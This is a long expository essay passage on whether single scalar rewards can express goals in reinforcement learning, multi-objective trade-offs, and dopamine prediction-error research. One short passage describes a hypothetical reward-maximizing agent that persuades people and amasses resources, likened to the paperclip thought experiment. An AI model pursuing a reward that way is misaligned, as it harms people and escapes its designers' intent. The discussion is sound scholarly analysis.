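With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, about a million. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues avoid most of the comparisons between them. They compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the policies outside the set that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. If only one policy is acceptable, it has thirty neighbours. These comparisons are enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any bad policy into the best one. The best policy is in the set, so the last policy before the series enters the set is a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the bad policy, and every acceptable policy is better than the neighbour, so every acceptable policy is also better than the bad one.

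The method is fast only if the rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem for orderings of policies becomes NP-hard when the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

Alice can also look for one reward that works in several environments by putting all the inequalities into one program. Each environment can have a reward that works even when no single reward works in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, two environments have the same states and buttons, but the button that keeps Bob where he is in one environment moves him in the other. Bob should press button 1 in the first state and button 2 in the second. In one environment this keeps him in the first state, so that state needs the higher reward, while in the other environment the second state needs it. They conclude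 that Alice has to know which environment Bob will inhabit. The example supports this only for rewards that depend on the state alone, as their proof assumes. If Alice could reward the button presses themselves, one reward would work in both environments.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. They tested 200 sets for each setting while varying six features, including the number of states and the discount factor. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward. The strict version, which requires the acceptable policies to tie for best, failed more often than the looser one. Failures also became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the lamp example, where the two acceptable policies differ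 in both rooms. The failures therefore aren't confined to contrived cases, but the experiment doesn't measure how often real goals would fail, because people rarely want policies picked at random.

In a second experiment, a standard learning program trained on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 percent of moves slipped sideways. Two policies were acceptable, both extremely cautious. Under either one, when the program is next to the fire, it never aims toward the goal but chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it on. With rewards from Abel and colleagues' algorithm, the program quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The usual rewards express a different task and so favour other policies, but they aren't worse in general.

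### Adding memory to the state

We can fix the lamp example by adding a very small memory. The state in the hall now includes whether the kitchen lamp is on, and the robot gets a reward of 1 there if the lamps match. The matching routines then earn 1 and the others earn 0. In general, any preference that satisfies the four classic axioms has a Markov reward if the state contains the whole history, but then the agent needs the same impossible memory as before. The fix is useful only if a short summary of the history is enough. A robot that must make all the lamps in a large house match needs to remember only the first one. But if the upper floor must repeat the pattern of thirty lamps on the lower floor, the robot has to distinguish about a billion patterns.

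For many goals, the only summary of the past an agent needs is a running total, like the one Bellman and Lehman gave the indebted mine owner. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this total the stock and adds it to the state. In one example, an agent should collect exactly three apples. Without a count, it can't know when to stop. With a stock that starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, its goal is to finish as close to zero as possible. The same agent will collect two apples if the stock starts at −2, so it doesn't need new training for every number. We can turn this goal into an ordinary reward by rewarding the agent for how much each step reduces its distance from zero. It then gets 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for the fourth. This is the same as the earlier reward with perfect memory,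 except that the agent remembers a count instead of the whole history.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also tried the idea on Pong, a video game of table tennis. By setting the starting stock, they could get one trained agent to reach various final scores. So the repair can work in practice, at least when the designer knows which total matters.

Ávila Pires and colleagues' theory also shows where a running total is not enough for planning one step at a time. For example, an agent can wait or take a coin worth 1, which ends the task. Its goal is to maximize the probability of ending with more than nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a coin taken after ten steps still adds about 0.35, so waiting one more step never lowers the probability if the agent takes the coin later. A planner that considers one step at a time may therefore always choose to wait and never get the coin. To exclude such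 cases in tasks without an end, Ávila Pires and colleagues require that a small change in the possible returns never causes a sudden change in the objective. They don't know whether a weaker condition would be enough.

A reward machine, a more flexible kind of memory, is a small program that switches between a fixed number of internal states as events occur and sets the rewards accordingly. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare reward machines with 16 other ways of specifying a goal. They find that reward machines can express every goal that ordinary Markov rewards can, and some that they can't, but not every possible goal.

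Suppose an owner wants a robot to leave the house at some point and doesn't care when. A robot that leaves with a probability of 1 percent each minute will almost surely leave eventually, so to her it is as good as one that leaves with a probability of 50 percent. A robot that never leaves is worse. A reward machine with a fixed discount factor below 1 can't express this preference, even with more memory. Under such a machine, a tiny change in a policy's probabilities causes only a tiny change in its value. If all the robots that might leave have the same value, however small their chance per minute, the robot that never leaves must have that value too. A reward of 1 at the door without discounting would rank the robots correctly, because a delay then doesn't reduce the total reward, as in the maze. Subramani and colleagues point out that the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, like the results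 of Pitis and of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, relies on discounts that vary from one transition to the next, while most reinforcement learning uses a single fixed discount.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 methods are too hard to optimize in general. They leave open which method best balances what it can express with what an agent can learn from it.

### Finding the reward and learning from it

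Even when a theorem guarantees that a reward exists, someone still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds one from a person's preferences. It ranks all possible transitions, both alone and repeated twice, from worst to best. For each one, it then narrows down the odds at which the person would be indifferent between it and a gamble on the best and the worst. If queueing once is worth −1 and queueing twice is worth −1.9, for example, the second time counts 0.9 times as much as the first, so the discount is 0.9. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions, but a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white camera image has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and nobody can state exact odds for each.

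Abel and colleagues' method requires Alice to know the whole environment and to be able to say which policies are acceptable. If she can write down even one acceptable policy, she could give it to Bob directly, and he wouldn't need a reward. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that when a goal is just a list of behaviours, an intelligent agent has little left to do except carry them out. The impossibility results are still valid, but a designer usually turns to reinforcement learning because she doesn't know in detail what good behaviour looks like.

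A correct reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn, a question Abel and colleagues set aside in their proofs. For a lock with a ten-digit combination, a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 for everything else expresses the goal perfectly, but an agent that tries combinations at random will need ten billion attempts on average before it receives any reward. If the agent receives 0.1 as soon as it dials a correct digit, it can find the digits one by one in about a hundred tries. Both rewards have the same best policy, but the designer must already know the combination to reward individual digits.

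## What happens when a goal has several parts?

The owner of Anaconda and Bonanza wanted only gold, but most people want several things at once. People in a town downstream of a mine may want both the gold and a river they can drink from. Before an agent can learn from a single reward, someone has to combine these wants into one number, a step called scalarization. Researchers disagree about how much this step loses.

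### The dispute over "reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent that maximizes one reward in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities we associate with intelligence. Its best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A good player has to balance attack against defence, and influence over the board against secure territory. AlphaZero learned to make these trade-offs from this reward alone, because players who get the balance wrong lose. So an agent that weighs many considerations doesn't necessarily need many rewards. The paper also argues that when a designer has several objectives, one number can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

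Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a game like Go may have a single clear objective. Their strongest objection to scalar reward is that outside such games, the best compromise between two objectives may be one that no choice of weights would select.

Each side also claims to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues think that methods for several objectives solve special cases, and that a solution to the general problem of maximizing one cumulative reward would cover them too. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They are right about the format, but an agent can't use a list to decide what to do until someone adds a rule for comparing lists.

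### Gold, water and weighted sums

Suppose a machine in a valley can dig for gold or filter the river, and it follows one of three plans for a year:

| Plan | Gold (kg) | Clean water (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold plan | 10 | 0 |
| Water plan | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

The compromise yields 4 of each and not 5 because switching between the two jobs wastes time. Let a kilogram of gold have weight w and a month of clean water weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The scores are

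$$\text{gold plan}=10w,\qquad \text{water plan}=10(1-w),\qquad \text{compromise}=4w+4(1-w)=4$$

Either w or 1 − w is at least 1/2, so either the gold plan or the water plan scores at least 5. The compromise always scores 4, so the machine never chooses it. A designer who wants the compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights, because that only switches the machine between the two extreme plans.

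The reason is easier to see on a graph where each plan is a point, with gold on the horizontal axis and water on the vertical axis. A rubber band stretched around the points would enclose their convex hull, which contains every average outcome the town could get by choosing among the plans at random. Maximizing a weighted sum selects the plan farthest in some direction up and to the right, and the weights set that direction. The compromise is never selected because it lies inside the hull, below the straight line between the gold plan and the water plan. If it yielded 6 of each, it would lie above that line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

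Now suppose the town tosses a coin each January to choose between the gold plan and the water plan. On average it gets 5 of each, which is more of both than the compromise yields, so someone who cares only about long-run averages has no reason to want the compromise. But each year brings either gold and a foul river or clean water and no gold, and the better average doesn't help a town that needs to drink every year.

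### Minimums, priorities and limits

A designer isn't restricted to weighted sums. She could score a year by whichever is smaller, the kilograms of gold or the months of clean water. This is a non-linear scalarization, and the result depends on whether she takes the minimum before or after averaging:

| Plan | Minimum in each year, then averaged | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gold plan | 0 | 0 |
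| Water plan | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 5 |

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the middle column the expected scalarized return and the right column the scalarized expected return. The town should use the first because it needs drinkable water every year. A government that adds up gold and clean months across a hundred such valleys might prefer the second.

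A single reward can produce the middle column, provided it isn't a weighted sum. If the machine receives the minimum as its reward at the end of each year, it does best with the compromise. But no single reward can make the coin flip better than both of the plans it mixes, because the flip's expected reward is the average of theirs.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that with such an end-of-year reward, the machine gets no feedback for most of the year, so it learns slowly. It also has to know both running totals, just as the mine owner with a debt had to know what was in the vault. They ask why anyone would give the machine both totals and then train it only on their combination.

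The designer can partly fix the lack of feedback. If rewards are not discounted, the designer can give the agent each change in the minimum as a reward when it happens, as with the patient's tablets. This works even in the case that worries Vamplew and colleagues, in which a total passes a required level and later falls back, because the fall then takes away the reward that the rise added. The agent still needs to remember the totals.

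Some towns might insist that water always comes first and that gold matters only when two plans provide equal water. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Weights of 2 for water and 1 for gold rank the three plans correctly, with 20 points for the water plan, 12 for the compromise and 10 for the gold plan, but they get some lotteries wrong. A lottery with a 61 percent chance of the gold plan and a 39 percent chance of the water plan averages 6.1 kg of gold and 3.9 months of water. The town prefers the compromise, which has slightly more water, but a weighted sum agrees only if a month of water counts for more than 21 kg of gold. If the chance of the gold plan is 60.1 percent, a month of water must count for more than 201 kg, and no finite weight is large enough for every such lottery. Few people have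 priorities this strict, which would mean turning down any amount of gold to avoid one more minute of dirty water.

A limit is more realistic. Suppose the town wants as much gold as possible with at least 4 months of clean water a year. The compromise is then the best of the three plans. A single reward can express this too, if it equals the year's gold when the river was clean for at least 4 months and −1 when it wasn't. But if the limit applies to the average over many years, the best choice is a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the gold plan, which averages 6 kg of gold and exactly 4 months of clean water. The river then has no clean water in six years out of ten. No single reward can make this lottery better than both of the plans in it, for the same reason as with the coin flip.

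### What Skalse and Abate proved

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove theorems that cover examples like these. They assume that the reward is a single number and Markov, so it can't depend on running totals unless the state includes them. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies.

Their theorem on several objectives covers any ranking of policies that depends only on each objective's expected return. One Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Roughly, this is because two policies with the same average gold and the same average water must rank equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns. An expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by expected visits, so it is a linear function of the visits. If that function depends only on average gold and average water, it must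 be a weighted sum of the two. A single Markov reward therefore can't express maximizing the worst objective, counting how many objectives reach a target, strict priority, or maximizing one objective subject to a limit on another, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups in 1955. Suppose utilities represent the preferences of each member and of the group, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate had to extend the argument because an agent may face infinitely many possible histories and can bring about only some of the gambles over them.

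Skalse and Abate concede that the problem would nearly disappear if a task were only "follow this policy", because any fixed policy that doesn't randomize is optimal under some Markov reward. In the valley, the designer could reward the machine for each step of the compromise plan, but she would have to know the plan already. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies agents do find. This is a good reason to want more than the best policy ranked correctly, but a weaker reason to demand every comparison, including those between lotteries that no designer will ever think about. They leave open how much a designer would lose by using the closest available single reward.

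Their theorem on risk contradicts Silver and colleagues more directly. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than a 50 percent chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually explain this with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, the certain 5 is worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't find a second reward whose return is the square root of the original return if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and every sequence of states and actions counts. Any Markov reward that ranks all the sequences in the same order has a return equal to the old one multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the attitude to risk stays the same. There are exceptions in some environments, such as those where the agent can never return to an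 earlier state, but the designer has to know the environment well to use them.

The conflict mostly comes from the word "Markov". Silver and colleagues define the environment so that the reward may depend on the whole history. Such a reward can depend on the running total and give less for each additional unit, so it can express the square root. Skalse and Abate's earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, presents the results as disproving the hypothesis. The results disprove the hypothesis only if Sutton's "received scalar signal" has to be Markov, and his wording doesn't require that. The later paper makes the narrower claim about Markov rewards.

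Even a reward that depends on the agent's entire history cannot capture some other attitudes to risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* mentions a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million removed from both sides, so these choices violate the independence axiom. No assignment of utilities to the amounts can produce both preferences.

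Skalse and Abate call their last group of tasks modal. These tasks concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". In the valley, the town might tell the machine never to bring the river to a state from which it can't recover. For any one valley, an ordinary reward can express this by penalizing each such state. Another valley has a different list of these states, so the old reward no longer fits. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward works in every environment unless the modal part of the task makes no difference. An ordinary reward always exists for a given environment, but the designer has to know the environment to find it. Designers often train an agent in a simulator that is slightly wrong, and then a general instruction to avoid states from which the river can't recover is safer than a list of those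 states taken from the simulator.

### Rewards with several numbers

If one number isn't enough, a designer can give the agent several. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies rewards that are lists of numbers, where a policy is acceptable if its expected return for each number reaches a set minimum.

Two rewards can solve the problem of the two lamps that must match. One gives +1 for lighting the kitchen lamp and −1 for lighting the hall lamp, and the other does the reverse. The robot passes only if both returns are at least 0. If both lamps are on or both are off, both returns are 0 and the robot passes. If only one lamp is on, one return is −1 and the robot fails. No single Markov reward could separate the passing policies from the failing ones by their returns.

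But the list fails when the robot tosses a separate coin in each room. Its lamps then differ half the time, but each lamp is on half the time, so both expected returns are 0 and the robot passes. This bad policy has the same average visits to each state and action as an even mixture of the two good ones. Miura proves that some list of rewards works exactly when no bad policy's average visits equal a weighted average of the good policies' visits (that is, lie in their convex hull). If none of the policies randomize, and no good policy has the same average visits as a bad one, a list always exists and needs no more entries than there are bad policies. Lists of rewards can therefore express more than single rewards can, but not everything. Miura doesn't provide a method for finding the list, and his setup separates good policies from bad ones but doesn't rank them.

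### Who combines the objectives, and when?

After Vamplew and his co-authors gave a talk on the subject in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They partly agree, because an agent with several rewards still has to settle on one action. In the design they prefer, the agent receives the separate rewards and a utility function that combines them. The agent does this scalarization itself, after it has learned what each action does for each objective.

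An agent that keeps the parts of its goal separate can adapt more quickly when people change their minds. With equal weights, the gold plan and the water plan both score 5, and an agent that has seen only those scores can't tell which plan fouls the river. If the town later decides that water is worth twice as much, that agent has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that has stored the separate scores, (10, 0) and (0, 10), can recalculate at once. It can also report the trade-off it made, or offer several policies and let a person choose. Vamplew and colleagues admit that these methods need more computation and that researchers have studied them much less. They estimate that less than 1 percent of reinforcement learning research is on them.

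Vamplew and colleagues also argue for separate safety and ethics objectives. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns which abilities an agent will develop, not whether we would welcome them, so the comparison doesn't refute it. Extra objectives also protect only what someone thought to include. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They want the system to recognize its uncertainty about this trade-off and ask a person or shut down. Separate objectives make that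 uncertainty easier to locate, but the system still needs a way to measure it.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the geometric argument to chatbots. When developers add up scores for helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer can make up for a serious safety violation, so Bao and colleagues recommend strict priorities or limits wherever a rule is supposed to be absolute. In a pilot with 91 difficult prompts and four models, they judged that only 13.7 percent of the answers properly recognized and handled the underlying conflict, disagreement or ambiguity. The pilot didn't compare models trained on one reward with models trained on several, so it can't show whether adding up the scores caused the failures.

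### Values without a common measure

So far the town has always known which outcomes it prefers. Abel and colleagues raise the possibility that some goods can't be ranked against each other at all. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Perhaps a walk on the beach and a good breakfast also have no common measure of value. A reward function still ranks them, because it assigns a number to each. As early as 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann criticized the requirement that a person's preferences rank all outcomes, because it is so hard to meet.

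An agent has to choose even when it can't rank its options, so its choice doesn't prove that it had a ranking. The machine in the valley will do something this year, and whatever it does gives it some gold and some water. A town council that can't rank the gold plan against the water plan may just pick one, and so may the woman torn between nursing and the cello.

Choosing without a ranking can also lead to losses. If the council treats "can't rank" as permission to swap, it could give up 10 kg of gold for 10 months of clean water, then give up the water for 9 kg of gold, losing a kilogram for nothing. It can prevent this by remembering what it has turned down and never accepting something plainly worse. So an agent can act sensibly without a complete ranking, but again it needs a memory. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they are assuming when they write down a reward and to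 stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that designers should give up rewards.

### The argument from evolution

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that living things have the kinds of goals that a single reward can't express. They concede that having many drives isn't enough to show this. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and the state can include hunger to account for food mattering more to a hungry animal. This weakens one argument by Vamplew and colleagues, that the brain can't have a single objective because the relative value of food and drink changes with an animal's needs.

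According to Hamidi and Deacon, a drive that works as a limit can't be combined with other drives. Body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal bounds, so an animal has to keep them within range and gains nothing by maximizing them. Their example is an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a set limit. They hold that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. The valley example shows a violation of independence. Suppose again that the town wants an average of at least 4 months of clean water and then as much gold as possible. It prefers the compromise to the gold plan, which breaks the limit. Now mix each of them half and half with the water plan. The gold plan becomes an average of 5 kg and 5 months, and the compromise becomes 2 kg and 7 months. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the town prefers the one made with the gold plan,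 which has more gold. Mixing the same plan into both options has reversed the town's preference, which independence forbids.

Continuity fails at the edge of the limit. The town ranks the compromise above the water plan and the water plan above the gold plan. Continuity then requires some gamble between the compromise and the gold plan that the town finds exactly as good as the water plan. But even a one-in-a-million chance of the gold plan pulls the average below 4 months, so the town ranks every gamble between the two below the water plan.

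The mathematics is sound, but it assumes the limit applies to an average. An animal dies when its actual temperature gets too high, whatever its average was, and a single reward can express this by treating death as a very bad outcome. An animal with a fixed limit on its probability of death would violate the axioms. If it instead accepted a little more risk for enough extra food, at a steady rate of exchange, one number would describe its goal. Which of these animals do is an empirical question that the argument from lethal limits doesn't settle.

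Hamidi and Deacon also claim that evolution violates completeness, because grass and grasshoppers both survive in different niches and neither is better than the other. That seems right, but completeness is a condition on the preferences of an agent with a goal, and evolution isn't an agent. A grasshopper may still be able to rank two meals even if grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked.

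## Does the brain reduce everything to one number?

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to choose between food and water, whether or not the two can be measured on a common scale. Neuroscientists have looked for such a scale in the brain, mostly in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, a small group of cells whose branches reach much of the forebrain. Most researchers interpret these cells' brief bursts and pauses, known as phasic dopamine, as a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Popular articles, by contrast, often call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical or its reward signal.

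### A signal about surprises

The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton and Barto developed in the 1980s:

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(\text{now})-V(\text{before})$$

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(before) is the return the animal expected a moment ago, and V(now) is the return it expects from here on. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and a tone always sounds one step before the juice. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so before it sounds the animal expects a return of roughly zero.

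| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
| The tone sounds, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | Burst |
| Juice follows the tone, after training | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | No change |
| No juice follows the tone, after training | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | Pause |

The monkey learns by shifting its old expectation by some fraction of the error. If the fraction is a fifth, the value of the tone rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, while the error at the juice shrinks from 10 to 8, 6.4 and 5.12. Eventually the juice causes no error, even though the monkey still receives it.

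Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist, had spent years recording this pattern in monkeys before anyone connected it to the formula. The British Neuroscience Association credits Peter Dayan with making the connection, because he recognized a signal from artificial intelligence in Schultz's recordings. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described the match. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) estimates that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fitted the pattern, and the claim was never about all of them.

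Showing that the brain uses the signal to learn takes more than a formula that matches some recordings. Better evidence comes from blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a flash of light added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons. The rats then did learn about the added cue, as if the food had been better than expected.

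A prediction error is a poor measure of how well off an animal is. If a monkey gets 1 ml of juice every time, its dopamine neurons don't respond to the juice, but if it is used to 0.2 ml, they fire a burst when it gets 0.5 ml. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) argues that this is useful. Each pleasant surprise raises the animal's expectations, so it needs a better reward to get the same burst, and this draws it toward the best rewards available. He adds that the mechanism may also make us restless and greedy.

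Whether the brain uses one number depends on what the number is for. An animal might compare its options on a single scale when it chooses. Its dopamine neurons might also broadcast a single teaching signal, and the animal might have a single goal, as the reward hypothesis would suggest. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A shopper can value both bread and shoes in euros while keeping separate notes on bakers and cobblers, and her consistent valuations don't show that she has only one goal.

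### One scale for choosing

The best evidence for a common scale combines neural recordings with measurements of the animals' preferences. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, offered two monkeys a choice between a certain amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. If we set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. The amount that the monkey values equally to an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml then has a utility of 0.25, and further gambles give the rest of the utility curve.

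The curves were steepest in the middle, so an extra sip mattered most to the monkeys when the drink was medium-sized. The curves also predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 gambles that Stauffer and colleagues hadn't used to build the curves.

They then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose, so it was clear what the animals expected. The three gambles offered 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. In each, the larger drink exceeded the average by 0.15 ml. Neurons that tracked volume would have responded equally to all three surprises. But the response to 0.8 ml was about twice as large as the others, with an effect size of 1.4 compared with 0.7 for 0.4 ml and 0.6 for 1.2 ml. The neurons seemed to respond to the extra utility rather than the extra juice.

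This held only for good surprises. When the monkeys got the smaller drink, the neurons as a group showed no reliable relation to utility. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they have little room to signal how bad a disappointment is by firing less. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that the firing rate can rise about five times as far as it can fall.

These drinks were all juice, but a common scale is more interesting if it covers different goods. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Armin Lak and colleagues compared juice with mashed banana. A monkey chose between pairs of pictures, with each picture standing for a certain amount of juice or banana, and its choices gave a subjective value for each of the five rewards. The researchers then showed the pictures one at a time and recorded the monkey's dopamine neurons. The responses followed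 these values across food and drink. The test with banana involved 19 neurons from one monkey, while a related test with different juices and risks involved 77 neurons from two.

Preferences like these are averages over many choices, but an animal may want the same drink more at one moment than at the next. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) measured how much monkeys wanted juice on each trial by having two of them bid for it against a computer. A monkey started each trial with 1.2 ml of water and moved a lever to set how much of it to bid. The computer then made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was at least as high, it got the juice and gave up as much water as the computer had bid. If not, it kept all the water and got no juice.

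In this auction the best strategy is to bid exactly what the juice is worth. If the juice is worth 0.7 ml of water to the monkey, a bid of 0.7 avoids two mistakes. If the monkey bids 0.9 and the computer bids 0.8, the monkey wins but gives up 0.1 ml more water than the juice is worth. If it bids 0.5 and the computer bids 0.6, it misses a chance to get the juice for 0.6 ml.

The monkeys, which had years of practice, bid more for larger drinks, but their bids for the same drink varied from trial to trial. Hill and colleagues recorded 145 probable dopamine neurons in one monkey and 123 in the other, and the responses of 41 and 32 of them varied with the bids. For the same amount of juice, these neurons responded more strongly when the monkey was about to bid more. They make up a little over a quarter of the cells, but chance alone would produce only about seven and six at the usual 5 percent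 threshold.

Together, the three experiments make a strong case that many dopamine neurons reflect what a reward is worth to the animal rather than its physical amount. But all three came from Schultz's laboratory, so they are less independent than they look, and they used highly trained monkeys and a narrow range of goods. Schultz reports that monkeys' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, three of the four classic axioms. Those choices were between small rewards in a laboratory, however, and a monkey may have no stable ranking of, for example, juice against the company of its group.

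### One broadcast or many?

Dopamine neurons don't all send the same signal, and some of the evidence for this comes from the same cells that had supported the idea of a common scale. A single broadcast had long seemed plausible partly because one dopamine neuron can reach a large part of the striatum, a region involved in learning and choosing actions, and so seemed badly suited to delivering separate messages.

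Millidge and colleagues reanalysed Lak's 19 neurons to test whether each responded to value in the same way for juice and for banana, and found that seven did not. Chance would produce about one such neuron, and none of a thousand random shuffles of the juice and banana labels produced as many as seven. The largest helping of banana and the largest drink of juice were the monkey's two favourite rewards, so a single signal should have risen for both, but two neurons fired much less at the sign of banana. Across all 19, neurons that responded strongly to the juice were no more likely to respond strongly to the banana.

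The activity of all 19 neurons still rose with subjective value, so the reanalysis adds to the original finding without overturning it. Most cells seemed to carry a mixture of food and drink signals, with more food in some and more drink in others. Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary because it uses data from only one monkey, but they know of no other published recordings that could settle the question.

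Separate errors for each kind of reward could teach an animal more than a single total error. Suppose a tone has always predicted juice worth 6, and one day banana worth 6 arrives instead. The total error is 6 − 6 = 0, so an animal with one signal learns nothing. An animal with two signals has an error of −6 for juice and +6 for banana, so it can learn that the tone now predicts banana.

Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, found a different kind of variety in data from mice navigating a virtual maze. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* reports that he first expected the standard theory to explain the recordings easily. But some neurons responded to what the mouse saw, and others to its movements or to the demands of the task. Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues later proposed that each dopamine neuron receives only part of the information the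 brain uses to predict reward, and so computes an error for that part. One cell might signal how much a tower on the left changes the expected reward, and another how much the mouse's position does. When the reward arrives, all the cells receive information about it, which would explain why they respond much more alike at that moment.

In this model, the errors are still reduced to one number. If three neurons have errors of +3, −1 and 0, any cell that receives all three gets a total of +2, the same as under the standard theory. The errors differ because of how the neurons are wired, and the differences don't affect learning as long as the signals mix on arrival. The evidence for the model is suggestive. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes dopamine neurons with visual responses of the kind the model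 predicts, but notes that these responses could also come from the superior colliculus, a part of the brain that processes vision by another route.

Other results are harder to explain with a single reward error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in 14 rats that were learning about cues with no value. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D, but no food followed any of them, so the formula gives an error of zero throughout. Yet dopamine rose at each cue. The response faded with repetition, as expected of a response to novelty, but it faded faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't.

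To check that familiarity alone didn't explain this, Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the cues for another five rats. The response to B and D came back at once, though the rats had met both cues many times. It also returned in six more rats when the partners were swapped so that A came before D. If surprise is itself rewarding, a single number could still explain these responses, but it would then measure surprise as well as food. The rats had also learned which cues went together. When B later came to signal food, rats with an intact orbitofrontal cortex (a region that helps animals draw inferences) also looked for food in response to A, though food had never followed A.

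The clearest evidence against a single broadcast comes from measuring dopamine in several places at once. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements in seven mice trained to expect water after a tone. On trials when the researchers withheld the water, dopamine fell in the two striatal areas they recorded, as the theory predicts, but rose in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Because dopamine changed in opposite directions, these regions can't all have received the same prediction error.

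Bouchard and colleagues also blew puffs of air at the mice. The mice licked less for water after a puff, so they clearly disliked it, but dopamine rose in all four regions. Bouchard and colleagues explain this as a combination of prediction error and the physical strength of the stimulus, with weights that vary by region. The explanation depends partly on their assumption that a puff of air is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water.

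### Repair or replace?

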